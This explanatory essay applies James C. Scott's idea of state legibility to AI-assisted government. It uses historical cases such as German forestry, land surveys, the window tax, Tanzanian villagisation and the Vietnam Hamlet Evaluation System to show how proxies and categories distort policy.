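# How AI-made legibility of populations can distort the aims of government

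## What does it mean to make a population legible, and how can that distort a government's aims?

A population or territory is legible when officials have recorded it in standard, simplified terms so that they can act on it from a distance. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why ambitious government schemes fail the people they are meant to help. A census makes a town legible, as does a cadastral map, which shows each parcel of land with its boundary and its owner or taxpayer. Governments have made such records for centuries, and they now also use artificial intelligence to make them from consultation letters, phone records, satellite images and case files. They allocate money and write rules based on the results.

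*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott's short restatement of the book, describes early state officials who had only a vague idea of how many people they ruled, what those people owned and what their fields yielded. Even the size of a bushel varied from place to place. Rulers therefore either taxed too heavily, which provoked flight or revolt, or raised less than they could have. Permanent surnames were one remedy. In 1427 Florence tried to list its inhabitants with their wealth, land and ages. About a third of households declared a second name in the city, a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott takes the falling share as a measure of how far the administration reached. The Tuscans understood what the list was for and were slow to cooperate, and the project failed.

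Neighbours could identify each other without surnames, and Scott illustrates this kind of local naming with a road in Connecticut. Residents of Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while residents of Guilford call it the Durham Road. Four more nearby towns each have their own Durham Road. These names are useful to locals, who want to know where a road goes, but useless to an ambulance dispatcher, who needs one name for each road, so the state calls this one Route 77. The neighbours rely on local knowledge, which is practical, tied to a place or trade, and hard to write down as general rules. Scott calls it metis, from a Greek word for practical cunning. Road names are easy to list, but a farmer's sense of which field floods first is harder to record in a register.

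As the ambulance suggests, legibility can save lives, and it can also protect the weak from the strong. The economist J. Bradford DeLong made this point against Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes*. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, had also headed the emperor's bureaucracy. His tenant Anoup, whose cattle had died, wrote to beg for mercy and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. Anoup did not benefit from Justinian's inability to see what went on in the countryside. DeLong grants that a state with a clear view of society can still do terrible things to it. Scott thought that disaster required several other conditions besides legibility, including an overconfident plan and a state with the power to impose it.

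### The forest and the timber

Scott's model case is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The princely states wanted to manage their revenue rationally, and for the crown's forests they focused on one number, the income the treasury could take each year without depleting them.

The foresters' method, as Scott describes it in Cato Unbound, began with sample plots. They defined five classes of tree size and estimated the timber in a tree of each class by treating it as a cone, with a volume of one third of its base area times its height. Then they counted every tree in the sample. In modern notation, if a plot of area *a* holds *n*ᵢ trees of class *i*, each with volume *v*ᵢ, a forest of area *A* holds roughly (*A*/*a*) × Σ *n*ᵢ*v*ᵢ of timber. With assumptions about growth rates, the foresters could use that figure to draw up tables, and from those a felling plan.

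The calculation included only timber. Villagers also fed leaves to their animals and thatched roofs with them, gathered nuts and fruit, cut twigs for bedding and kindling, and took bark for medicine and tanning. These uses were left out because they brought the crown little revenue. The calculation also omitted the shrubs, fungi, insects and birds.

Then the foresters changed the forest to suit the calculation. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age and in straight rows. The new forest was easy to count, work crews could manage it by a few simple rules, and merchants could buy logs of uniform size. For nearly a century it gave steady yields at low cost, and German forestry became the world standard. In Scott's telling, catastrophe followed as storms and disease damaged the uniform stands, the trees exhausted the soil that the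 old forest had built up, and growth declined steeply.

Later research supports some of this and undermines the rest. The profession's own histories used to present scientific forestry as the necessary answer to over-exploited woods. Hölzl and Oosthoek call this argument a frequent trope in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, and the historian Joachim Radkau rejects it. According to a review of his book *Wood* on the blog Environment, Law, and History (2013), Radkau holds that eighteenth-century Europe never had a true wood shortage, and that wood seemed scarce because states wanted to control the supply and raise the price. User rights, enforced by wood courts, already governed the older woods, where animals grazed among trees that villagers cut back for fuel. If Radkau is right, this part of Scott's case is stronger, because the foresters displaced a working system they had not bothered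 to record.

However, forest cover across northern Europe stopped shrinking and began to grow after modern forestry arrived, and Hölzl and Oosthoek place the German states among the early cases. It is hard to say how much credit the foresters deserve, since this change generally came with industrialisation and the growth of cities. Hölzl and Oosthoek also point out that no central administration ever ran Germany's forests, except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany. In this history, "the state" therefore refers to a collection of princely governments.

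The catastrophe is the least well supported part of the story. A German report of 1923 described second and third crops of spruce in Saxony that grew poorly and looked sick. Julian Evans, a forester who reviewed the world's records of successive tree crops, concluded in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites, and listed insects, air pollution and monoculture as other possible causes. His later review, FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, adds that subsequent investigations "have not confirmed an extensive problem". Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, used Central Europe's oldest experimental plots and found that spruce and beech stands now put on volume 10 to 30% faster than in 1960.

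Faster growth does not show that the monoculture was harmless. Pretzsch and his co-authors attribute it mainly to higher temperatures and longer growing seasons, which could mask damage to the soil, and Evans warns that foresters rarely kept records from one crop to the next. Planting spruce on the wrong site is also the mistake one would expect from people who apply a uniform rule without asking anyone who knows the land. But local custom did harm too. FAO lists the end of litter raking among the reasons for faster growth. This old practice of gathering fallen leaves and needles from the forest floor strips nutrients from the soil.

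Scott also links the monoculture to the German word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", but the chronology counts against this link. European History Online's *Waldsterben (Forest Dieback) in the 1980s* connects the term with damage that spread from the 1980s and that people blamed on air pollution and acid rain. A 1981 *Der Spiegel* report, translated in German History Intersections' *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series*, describes firs withering even in a model mixed wood whose owner avoided toxic chemicals.

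His claim that uniform stands are fragile has held up better. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) relays reporting from *Science* on a huge dieback in German forests, where drought had left conifers vulnerable to bark beetles, and the fierce dispute over forestry that followed. Across Europe, growth remains above historic levels, but severe droughts interrupt it more and more often, according to *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends*. By the 1880s, German foresters were themselves warning of disease and exhausted soil under planted monocultures, and some argued for mixed stands and separate study of each site.

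Scott's example holds, though in a smaller form than he gave it. Officials wanted revenue, measured timber, and then rebuilt the forest so that it contained little else. People who had lived off the rest of the forest lost out even where the spruce grew well. In Bavaria, where forest officials pursued similar reforms, some villages spent decades in court defending their rights in the state forest and kept them, but in the Spessart hills the forest authority nearly always won.

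### From need to decision

Timber volume was a proxy, a measurable quantity that officials use in place of what matters to them. In another of Scott's examples, people changed a proxy because their taxes depended on it. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows. The number of openings tracked the size of a house closely, and an assessor could count them from the street. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover its losses by raising the rate per opening, but Scott writes that the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

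The five sizes of tree were categories, fixed classes into which officials sort people, land or statements when they make records. Most schemes also have a residual category, usually called "other", for whatever fits none of the named classes.

A government goes through several steps to respond to a need, and its picture of that need can become distorted at each one. The steps form a loop because people react to the government's decisions, and their reactions become part of the next record.

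| Link | What happens | Distortion that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Need to record | Officials write down some facts about people's lives | Omission: a need that nobody records has no influence on the decision |
| Record to category | Clerks or software put each case in a fixed class | Forced fit: a case lands in a class that misdescribes it, or in "other" |
| Category to summary or score | Analysts count, average or rank the cases | Loss in aggregation: small groups and local differences disappear into the total |
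| Summary to decision | Officials spend money or write a rule | Substitution: officials pursue the measure in place of the aim |
| Decision to response | People learn what the measure rewards | Manipulation: people change their behaviour or their reports to alter their score, a strategic response |
| Response to the next record | New records describe a population that the policy has already changed | Feedback: the errors of one round shape the next |

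Suppose a council wants its elderly residents to be safe in winter. It has no measure of safety, but gas engineers file the installation date of every boiler, so the council builds a register of boiler age. The register omits the fact that one widower keeps his new boiler off because he cannot pay the gas bill. It also omits the neighbour who looks in on him and the loose stair carpet that is more likely than the cold to put him in hospital.

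The register's form records boiler age as under ten years, ten to fifteen, or over fifteen, with no option for a home without a boiler. One woman heats her flat with two electric heaters. The clerk has to enter something, so he gives the age of the boiler in the basement, which serves only the shops downstairs, and she is now recorded as having modern heating.

Next the council averages boiler age by ward. One ward has 500 homes, including eleven cottages on a lane at its edge whose boilers are 25 years old. The other 489 boilers average 7.6 years, so the cottages raise the ward's average only to 8.0. The neighbouring ward averages 12, so it gets the money.

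The council offers a grant to replace any boiler over fifteen years old and sets itself a target for the number of replacements. Within a year the staff are reporting replacements to the councillors, and the councillors are discussing replacements. Nobody has decided to stop caring whether old people are warm. The question has simply dropped off the agenda, because the meeting already has a figure in front of it. (The saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

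Residents and landlords learn the rule too. A landlord with a fourteen-year-old boiler puts off replacing it, leaving his tenant with a failing boiler for the winter. Another says he has lost the installation papers and gives an earlier date. The following year, the register draws largely on grant applications, so it holds more about people who have boilers and can fill in forms, and less about everyone else. Because the register also shows a marked improvement, the council cuts the post of a home visitor, who knew about the widower, the electric heaters and the lane.

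No one in the story is stupid or malicious, and a register of boilers is worth having because it makes some people warmer. The council could have caught most of the errors by asking the home visitor, but it could not have asked her about every household in a large city. This is an old justification for simplifying, and often a good one. Offices tabulated dates and discarded letters because reading takes time.

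Artificial intelligence lowers that cost. A large language model is a computer program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to summarise, sort and answer questions about documents in ordinary language. With such models and related tools, a government can read free text and the digital traces that phones, payments and websites leave behind, at a scale no office could manage. The council could go through every letter, repair request and call transcript it holds, and might well find the widower's gas bill.

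Even a government with abundant data has to sort people into categories, and the data do not make the sorting accurate. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) applies Scott's idea to Facebook, which used its users' data to assign them to advertising categories. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 13% of users said the categories described them very accurately and 46% said somewhat accurately. Another 27% felt that the categories misrepresented them, and 11% had not been assigned any. Rinehart, who is white, looked up his own categories in 2016 and found that they included "African-American multicultural affinity", as did a white colleague's.

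## What did land surveys and standard categories leave out?

Tax offices and courts act on land registers, so a family can lose its field because of a wrong entry. The stakes are lower when Facebook puts a person in the wrong advertising category, since that person sees some irrelevant advertisements. It is also easy to see how land records differ from practice, because in many villages several people have held different rights in the same piece of ground.

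In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott describes an imaginary village of this kind, based on real practices in Southeast Asia. Its families hold land by customary tenure, with rights based on local custom and no written title. During the main growing season, each family farms certain plots and may plant only certain crops there. Every seven years the village redistributes the plots according to each family's size and number of able-bodied adults. After the main harvest the fields become common land, where anyone may glean, graze poultry or plant a quick dry-season crop. A family that plants a tree owns it wherever it now stands, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up. If a storm brings the tree down, the family keeps the trunk, the neighbours take the branches, and a poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs.

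The rules change with the harvest. When crops fail, better-off villagers have to feed, hire or share land with their poorer relatives, and in a long shortage a council of family heads may ration food. In a famine, women who have married into the village but have not yet had children get no food and must return to their home villages. Scott includes that last rule as a warning against romanticising custom.

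Real villages could be just as hard to map. On the large farms of Norway, each household owned a share of the farm's value rather than a particular piece of its ground. In Novoselok, a Russian village, a household might work as many as fifteen scattered strips, which gave it some land of every kind, so a bad year on one soil did not ruin it. The strips looked chaotic to outsiders, but villagers could adjust them by moving small stakes along one side of a field.

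### What the surveyor writes down

A cadastral map numbers each parcel of land, and a register links each number to the person who owes tax on that parcel. The map leaves the inside of the parcel blank. Officials may later add the soil class, the usual crop and the average yield, but the yield in a given year rarely matches the average.

Suppose a surveyor visits Scott's village in the third year of its seven-year cycle. He measures a plot with a mango tree at its edge and records it as parcel 14, half a hectare, owned by the family now planting it. His measurements are correct, but the record lets the family keep for good a plot it was due to give up four years later. The neighbours who planted the mango lose their tree. Anyone who brings ducks onto the stubble after the harvest is now trespassing. A couple who have had three children since the last sharing-out, and were counting on more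 land at the next, will get none.

Even the area of a plot may be of little use to a farmer. Scott writes that telling a farmer he is leasing twenty acres is about as helpful as telling a scholar he has bought six kilograms of books. Irish smallholders spoke of a "farm of one cow" or of two, because they wanted to know whether the land would feed a family.

The tax office has good reason to prefer parcel 14, because a single named owner gives it somebody to bill and something to seize if the bill goes unpaid. Early modern states had mostly taxed whole communities, whose officials understated the area under crops and exaggerated storm damage. The crown relied on local nobles and clergy to check these reports, and they took advantage of its ignorance. With a map and a register, a newly posted official could work from these records instead. Landlords wanted the same convenience, and in 1607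 the English surveyor John Norden was already promising them that a lord could see his whole estate from his chair.

A government could in theory write local customs down instead. Under Napoleon, a French deputy named Lalouette proposed to collect and classify local practices across the entire countryside and make them law. The practices turned out to vary from farm to farm and from year to year, so somebody would have had to choose which version became law, and local notables were well placed to have theirs chosen. Officials who wanted one national system of property also opposed the plan, and it never passed.

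### Bengal, France and the tenth window

In 1793 the East India Company, which then governed Bengal, permanently fixed the province's land revenue. Under this Permanent Settlement, it recognised the zamindars, who had long collected revenue from the cultivators, as owners of the land as long as they paid on time, and auctioned the estates of those who did not. According to Scott, the settlement created a class of full owners where none had existed, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary rights to the land and its products. He overstates how new this was, because zamindars under the Mughal emperors had already inherited and sold the right to collect revenue, which the Company turned into ownership of the land.

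It did so without surveying the fields. A list of names and sums, enforceable in court, was enough to cause the harm, and an accurate map would not have helped a tenant whom the law did not recognise. In 1885 the colonial government gave tenants firmer rights under the Bengal Tenancy Act and provided for field-by-field records that listed them as well as their landlords. These more detailed records eventually gave weaker people evidence they could use in court.

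France surveyed its land to make taxes fairer. The revolutionaries introduced a land tax in 1791 that was meant to be proportional to income from land, but nobody had reliable figures for that income. *The Limits of Informational Capacity* (Degrave 2024) cites an official report of 1817 that lists the rates people paid. Landowners in the department of Cantal paid 16.6% on average, and those in neighbouring Haute-Loire paid 10%. Within each department, some people paid as little as 2.4% and others 50%. In 1807 Napoleon's government began to map every plot in the country and send experts to value each one. They had covered a third of France by the time he fell in 1814.

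Legislators boasted in 1810 that landowners in the surveyed communes no longer had to fear arbitrary tax increases or the jealousy of their neighbours, but this was the government praising its own policy. Communes whose taxes had risen complained to the restored monarchy, which cancelled the changes. Their complaints are better evidence that the survey really moved the tax burden. A law of 1821 then made the survey optional, left the valuations to local landowners and gave up on evening out taxes between communes. The mapping continued until about 1846.

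Degrave compared 2,697 cantons, the small districts that the surveyors covered one by one, and also whole departments. Departments did not yield more land tax as the survey advanced. Their tax collectors became no more professional, and they spent as much as before on billeting soldiers with late payers. Who valued the land seems to have mattered more. By 1881, communes that state experts had surveyed before 1821 collected about 3.5% more direct tax per head than nearby communes surveyed later. Degrave suggests that people paid more willingly where an outsider had set the value. But the communes surveyed early also lay closer to administrative towns and on flatter land, and she could only partly correct for this.

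In Colombia, according to Sánchez-Talanquer's *One-Eyed State* (2020), landowners with disputed claims sought registration to secure their title, then manipulated the valuations to keep their taxes low. This differs from the usual account, in which the state imposes the map and landowners resist it.

In 1798, France introduced a tax on doors and windows, which led peasants to build homes with fewer openings. The following March, the legislature doubled the tax to close a budget gap (*Loi qui ordonne la perception, pour l'an VII, d'un supplément*, Bulletin des Lois). Homes with one door and one window were exempt from the increase, which spared the poorest households but made a second window more expensive.

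Britain had a similar tax from 1696 to 1851, and surviving records make it possible to measure how people responded. In *The Window Tax*, Schwab and Oates (2014) studied 493 homes, most of them in the market town of Ludlow, from 1747 to 1757. Houses with nine windows or fewer were exempt. A house with ten was taxed sixpence a year on every window, so the tenth window cost its owner 60 pence, or five shillings, a year. In the sample, 18.9% of homes had nine windows and only 4.3% had ten. The rate rose again at fifteen windows, and 17.8% of homes had fourteen while only 1.6% had fifteen.

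In 1761 Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a second sample, taken from Wiltshire and Hampshire after the change, 28.2% of houses had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The samples come from different counties, but a regional preference for seven windows seems unlikely to explain the gap.

Parliament wanted the window tax to fall on wealth, but the number of windows was a poor measure of it. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for ten pounds might have more windows than a London house renting for five hundred. Assessors also counted a tenement as one building, so two poor families with six windows each paid the rate for a house with twelve. In 1781 a doctor in Carlisle traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families had bricked up every window they could do without.

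### When the record has the law behind it

Scott calls this a kind of "fiscal Heisenberg principle", after the idea in physics that measuring a thing can disturb it. An official writes down a simplified version of some practice, and a court or tax office then treats that version as the truth. People who need to sell, borrow, inherit or save on tax arrange their affairs to match it, so the next official finds the record fairly accurate. In Prussia, foresters had replanted the woods to suit their timber tables, whereas in Bengal and the window-taxed towns the residents made much of the change themselves.

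A land survey may affect ownership even where the law doesn't treat the map as proof of it. France's cadastral map still has no legal value, yet Degrave found signs that communes privatised more common land after they were surveyed. Her measure is imprecise and covers about a third of departments, but it is plausible that surveying encouraged privatisation, because a commune with an official boundary and a valuation could see what it would earn by leasing out its pasture.

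People can also comply on paper and carry on as before. After 1906, the Russian prime minister Pyotr Stolypin tried to replace scattered strips of farmland with compact private farms. Scott reports that some peasants registered a consolidated farm but went on ploughing their old strips. The false records also hurt the state, which knew so little about what each farmer owned during the First World War that its grain levies ruined some farmers while others hoarded grain.

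### Surnames and castes

In much of Europe, surnames began as entries in registers kept by others. In Scott's account, a fourteenth-century English tax collector might find that 90% of the men in a population shared six first names. If a man offered no second name, the clerk invented one, often without the man ever learning of it. People began using these surnames once they were useful. When the law let eldest sons inherit their fathers' holdings, for example, a father's surname became part of the son's claim to the land.

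In November 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered every family to take a permanent surname. His officials drew up a catalogue of Spanish names and words for plants, minerals and places, and gave each town a few pages to choose from. Whole towns therefore had surnames beginning with the same letter, and in the Bikol region the surnames still run in alphabetical order from town to town along the coast. Clavería hoped that the new register would guarantee tax collection and stop people from moving without permission. The older local names had often indicated kinship or a stage of life, but the catalogue names gave neighbours no information about a family.

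The way officials recorded caste in India mattered more than an arbitrary surname from a catalogue, because caste affected marriage, work and status. British officials asked about caste from the first India-wide census of 1871–72. Herbert Risley, the commissioner of the 1901 census, had castes ranked by social precedence. Caste associations responded by petitioning for a higher rank or a more dignified name. In 1911, the census superintendent in Bengal reported that the petitions he had received weighed a maund and a half, or more than 50 kilograms.

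The anthropologist Bernard Cohn argued in *The Census, Social Structure and Objectification in South Asia* (1987) that the census changed how Indians thought about themselves. When people were asked to state their caste in a standard form, they began to see it as a fixed object, though they had previously lived with it and adapted it. Nicholas Dirks took the argument further in *Castes of Mind* (2001). He wrote that identities in India had once included sect, region, kingdom, occupation and lineage as well as caste, and that under British rule caste came to stand for the whole system.

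Other historians reply that the British found much of this already in place. Susan Bayly's *Caste, Society and Politics in India* (1999) describes how caste distinctions sharpened under Indian rulers in the eighteenth century. Norbert Peabody's *Cents, Sense, Census* (2001) shows that officials in the kingdom of Marwar were counting households by caste in the seventeenth century, and that early colonial counts relied on Indian clerks and their categories.

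Dirks never claimed that the British invented caste, so older lists do not refute him. They do weaken any version of the argument in which identities were fluid until foreign officials recorded them. The petitions fit both accounts. People would not have petitioned about a rank that meant nothing, so the hierarchy must already have mattered. But two castes could now take a dispute once confined to a few districts to a census commissioner, who would print one answer for the whole province. The census probably did more to standardise caste, and to make it worth organising around, than to create it.

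### The people in "other"

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied systems of categories, including the international classification of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. People stop noticing a classification until a case does not fit it. Those cases collect in a residual category, such as "other", which therefore shows where the classification fails. If doctors in one district put a tenth of deaths under "other" and doctors in the next put a third there, a health ministry has a reason to investigate, because the second group may be overworked or their patients may be dying of something the list does not name.

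The test works only if the form has a category for cases that don't fit and clerks are willing to use it. The boiler register had no such category, so it never recorded the woman with two electric heaters as a misfit.

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 defined a "coloured person" as anyone who was neither white nor, in the language of the act, a native. Families of very different origins therefore received the same official race, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry under other apartheid laws.

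Racial categories in today's data also have gaps. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) examines the data behind a dispute over whether COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, treated racial groups fairly. Journalists had compared its scores for Black and white defendants using records from Broward County, Florida. The county sorted people as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other, with no category for Pacific Islanders, whom the US census lists separately. One of the journalists did not know how the county had decided which group each person belonged to. Elsewhere in the United States, the sociologist Pamela Oliver has found that a person's recorded race can change from one file to another within a single jurisdiction.

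### Bhoomi

In 2000, the Indian state of Karnataka launched a computerised land register called Bhoomi, meaning "land". *India's Move To E-Governance Exposes Ancient System Flaws* (Acharya, 2003) reports that it covered 20 million rural records and some 6.7 million farmers. Under the paper system, farmers had faced bribery, fraud and long delays, and some could not get bank loans. With Bhoomi, The National reported, they could apply at a kiosk that queued requests in order of arrival, which made it much harder for officials to stall for a bribe. The World Bank praised the system, and it won a United Nations award for public service.

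Jairam Ramesh, the minister who presented that award, used the occasion to complain of "garbage in, garbage out", according to the Associated Press (2012). He thought the state should have corrected the old records before copying them. Rajeev Chawla, the civil servant who ran Bhoomi, agreed that the records contained errors, but said that correcting them first would have taken so long that new errors would have appeared in the meantime. He expected the bad entries to disappear gradually as land changed hands. That is reasonable for land that people sell, but a family that stays on its plot for forty years could wait a long time for a correction.

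The copying also added errors when data-entry staff had to convert local units of land into metric ones, according to a 2012 post on the LSE blogs. Software companies had built the databases to sweeping instructions from officials, with little attention to how people kept and corrected land records. Adapting the software to local practice would have cost more.

Solomon Benjamin and colleagues gave the harshest assessment in their 2007 study *Bhoomi: 'E-Governance', or, An Anti-Politics Machine Necessary to Globalize Bangalore?*, which drew on fieldwork around the state's capital. They reported that bribes had gone up, that land transactions took longer, and that very large buyers had used the system to acquire land on a huge scale as the city expanded. *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* builds on that work and argues that opening up land records may weaken poorer groups' hold on their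 land. *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (Raman and Benjamin, 2013) likewise describes digital titles as a tool in the struggle over who owns the city's land.

Before there was a central land database, a developer who wanted village land plausibly needed local people to tell him who held what, and they could delay him or bargain. With the database, he could find the parcels and the named owners from an office in the city. His search would not show a tenant, or a cousin with an unregistered half-share.

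The two sides were partly measuring different things. A farmer can get a copy of his record quickly and without a bribe while somebody buying land on the edge of Bangalore pays more bribes than ever. By 2025, 67% of a year's updates to the register went through with no manual intervention, according to *The Ground Reality* (Sukumaran, 2025). This leaves fewer clerks who can demand money, but also fewer who might spot a wrong name. The claim about large buyers is harder to judge, because Bangalore was having a land boom and they might have done just as well with paper records. Sales data from before and after the records went digital, in districts the boom did not reach, would help separate the effect of the database from that of the boom.

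## Why did some planned schemes fail while other legible states served people well?

Karnataka's officials copied their land records onto a computer, errors included, and left the farmers where they were. Other governments have moved the people to suit the record. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott names four conditions that together lead to the worst disasters:

1. Officials simplify nature and society into an administrative order that they can read and manage.
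2. They hold a high-modernist ideology, his term for strong confidence that experts can redesign society by scientific principles.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the plan through.
4. Civil society, meaning the associations, churches, unions and newspapers through which people organise outside government, is too weak to resist.

The first condition holds in every modern state, so most of the explanation has to come from the other three.

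### Tanzania's planned villages

When Tanzania became independent, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, its first president, wanted them to live in villages. He told parliament in 1962 that the country could not otherwise have tractors, schools, hospitals or clean water. In 1967 he added the socialist aim that people would farm together in *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages, so that the countryside would not split into rich farmers and hired labourers. He insisted that they should join by choice.

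Too few Tanzanians moved into ujamaa villages voluntarily. In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in the dry region of Dodoma should move within fourteen months. The region had suffered a famine the year before, and officials told people that only those in ujamaa villages would get relief in the next one. Planning teams had one day to design each village. In December 1973 Nyerere made village living compulsory nationwide. Soldiers and militia loaded families onto trucks, and in many places officials burned the houses so that nobody could go back.

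Scott puts the number of people moved at five million or more. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) cites estimates that 80 to 90% of the rural population ended up in the new villages, which would be about twice as many people. The figures probably differ partly because a person could live in a new village without having moved. Briggs (1979) notes in *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania* that officials in the Rufiji delta created villages by drawing boundaries around people who stayed where they were.

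Where people did move, officials usually chose the site for their own convenience. They preferred main roads, where they could easily reach and supervise a village. When Nyerere toured the Shinyanga district in early 1975, he found houses strung out in a single line for miles. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk a long way to any plot worth planting. Many villages were also far from water and firewood.

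The farmers could have predicted much of this. They had lived far apart because the land was poor, and many moved their fields or herds periodically. They also planted several crops together, such as coffee with bananas and beans. Agricultural officers wanted one crop per field in straight rows, which are easier to inspect, although evidence was already growing that some mixed plantings did well. Tea growers had to put all their bushes in one block to make the officers' work easier. *Operation Vijiji and Local Ecological Consciousness* (2007), a study of the Eastern Iraqw country, adds that accounts of the failure tend to overlook environmental concerns rooted in local cosmology.

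Tanzania had to import huge quantities of food from 1973 to 1975, at a cost of 1.2 billion shillings, which Nyerere said would have bought every family a cow. Scott blames the resettlement, and uprooting millions of farmers probably made the shortage worse. But the imports began before the national resettlement order of December 1973, and drought and rising world prices for oil and grain hit the country in the same years. The communal fields are better evidence against the plan, because villagers could compare them with their own plots every day. They put their effort into their own plots, which yielded more, while local officials overstated how much communal land was being farmed.

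Primary schooling did spread quickly in the 1970s, as Nyerere wanted, although it is hard to know how much of this depended on moving people. But *Operation Vijiji and its Aftermath* (2018), which follows the Mbulu district up to 2006, links the resettlement to four decades of land disputes.

The Ruvuma Development Association had already built what Nyerere described. It brought together fifteen villages in Tanzania's remote south-west, where young party activists had started farming communally in 1960. Nyerere sent visitors to see one of them. Then the government ordered every family there to grow an acre of tobacco. The villagers protested because they thought it was a lot of work for no profit. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and seized its assets. After that, villagers would have needed courage to tell the planners that they had picked the wrong site.

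### Soviet farms and a Brazilian capital

Tanzania's government wanted its policy to produce more food and got less, but Stalin's government got much of what it wanted. From 1929 it forced Soviet peasants to give up their land and animals to collective farms, where it could count the grain and take it directly. Many peasants slaughtered their livestock rather than hand it over. Between 1928 and 1931 the state roughly doubled the grain it collected, although the harvest had not grown. Several million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Collectivisation failed to raise output, but it worked as a way to extract grain and control the peasants. A scheme can therefore look successful in the government's own accounts even when the people living under it are starving.

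Brasília is an example of a plan that omitted people it needed. Brazil built the capital in the late 1950s on an almost empty plateau, with separate zones for work, housing and traffic. The planners provided for civil servants and expected the construction workers to leave. The workers stayed and built their own settlements, and some of them organised and pressed the government into recognising those settlements. By 1980, Scott reports, three quarters of the city's population lived in settlements the planners had not anticipated, while the planned core held less than half of the 557,000 people intended for it.

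The architects of Brasília were as confident as any Soviet planner. But an elected president had commissioned the city, there were few residents to uproot, and the people left out could resist. The city turned out inconvenient and unequal, but it still works as a capital. Tanzania falls between Brasília and the Soviet Union. Its one-party state used force, but it never enforced communal farming as brutally as the Soviets did, and many villagers slipped away or did as little as they could. In these three cases, at least, the harm grew with the state's power to coerce.

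### Scoring the hamlets of Vietnam

In earlier wars American commanders had judged progress largely by the ground they took. In Vietnam they had no front line to measure from, and *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how they struggled to find other measures. One was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967. Every month the American adviser in each district used a standard worksheet to grade its hamlets, or small settlements, from A to E. The worksheet covered both military matters, such as guerrilla attacks, and "development", such as schools, health care and public works. Staff in Saigon entered the grades into a computer to produce national totals.

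Late in 1967 American officials used these totals to announce that about two thirds of South Vietnam's population lived in secure areas, and they presented the figure as a sign of who was winning. At the end of January 1968 communist forces attacked towns and cities across the country in the Tet offensive. The attacks cast doubt on that use of the figure, though they did not directly refute the figure itself, since most hamlets were rural and the attackers concentrated on towns.

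*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), conducted for the army, tested the advisers' grades. Students from Saigon interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers turned the answers into grades using the same criteria. The correlation between the advisers' grades and those based on hamlet chiefs' answers was 0.35 overall and 0.53 on security, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. For ordinary residents it was 0.07. The advisers' grades were within one letter of the residents' in 68.9% of hamlets, compared with 66.8% expected by chance.

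More than half of the forty advisers in the study spoke no Vietnamese, and some had over eighty hamlets to grade. Three quarters of the advisers relied on the district chief for information, and nearly half relied on village and hamlet chiefs. In some cases, advisers may therefore have agreed with hamlet chiefs only because they were writing down what chiefs had told them.

Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound" for following district and national trends, and found no sign that advisers inflated their grades. They had some reason to discount the correlation of 0.07. Their own ratings of the interviews were rough, and villagers in a war zone may not speak freely to strangers. The interviewers also had to avoid the most dangerous hamlets. More than 80% of those they visited had a B or a C, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation. Still, an official in Saigon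 would have learned almost nothing from the grades about how life looked to the villagers.

The military then tried to take the adviser's opinion out of the score. From July 1969 advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a computer worked out the grade. It sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic it started by treating the five grades as equally likely and then applied Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

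P(grade *g* | answers) ∝ ∏ P(answer *j* | grade *g*)

The right-hand side multiplies the chances of getting each answer from a hamlet that truly deserves grade *g*. The computer then averaged the possible grades, counting A as 5 and E as 1 and weighting each by its probability. It rounded the result to a whole number, so a topic score of 4.4999 became a B and 4.5001 became an A. The program did more rounding as it combined the 19 topics into one grade.

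Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found that some of these probabilities came from a survey the designers had sent to officers in the field. The answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. Other officers' opinions had therefore replaced the advisers' in a less visible part of the calculation.

Air force planners used the final grade as one factor in choosing where to bomb. This allowed Dell and Querubin to compare hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold, which were nearly alike except that those below it were more likely to be bombed. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 38%. It also made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes and reduced access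 to primary school by 16 points. The damage to security then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated the scores but nobody circulated them, and hamlets on either side of a threshold fared alike. The harm therefore came from how planners used the scores. The scores showed them that a hamlet was insecure, but not who there supported the guerrillas or why.

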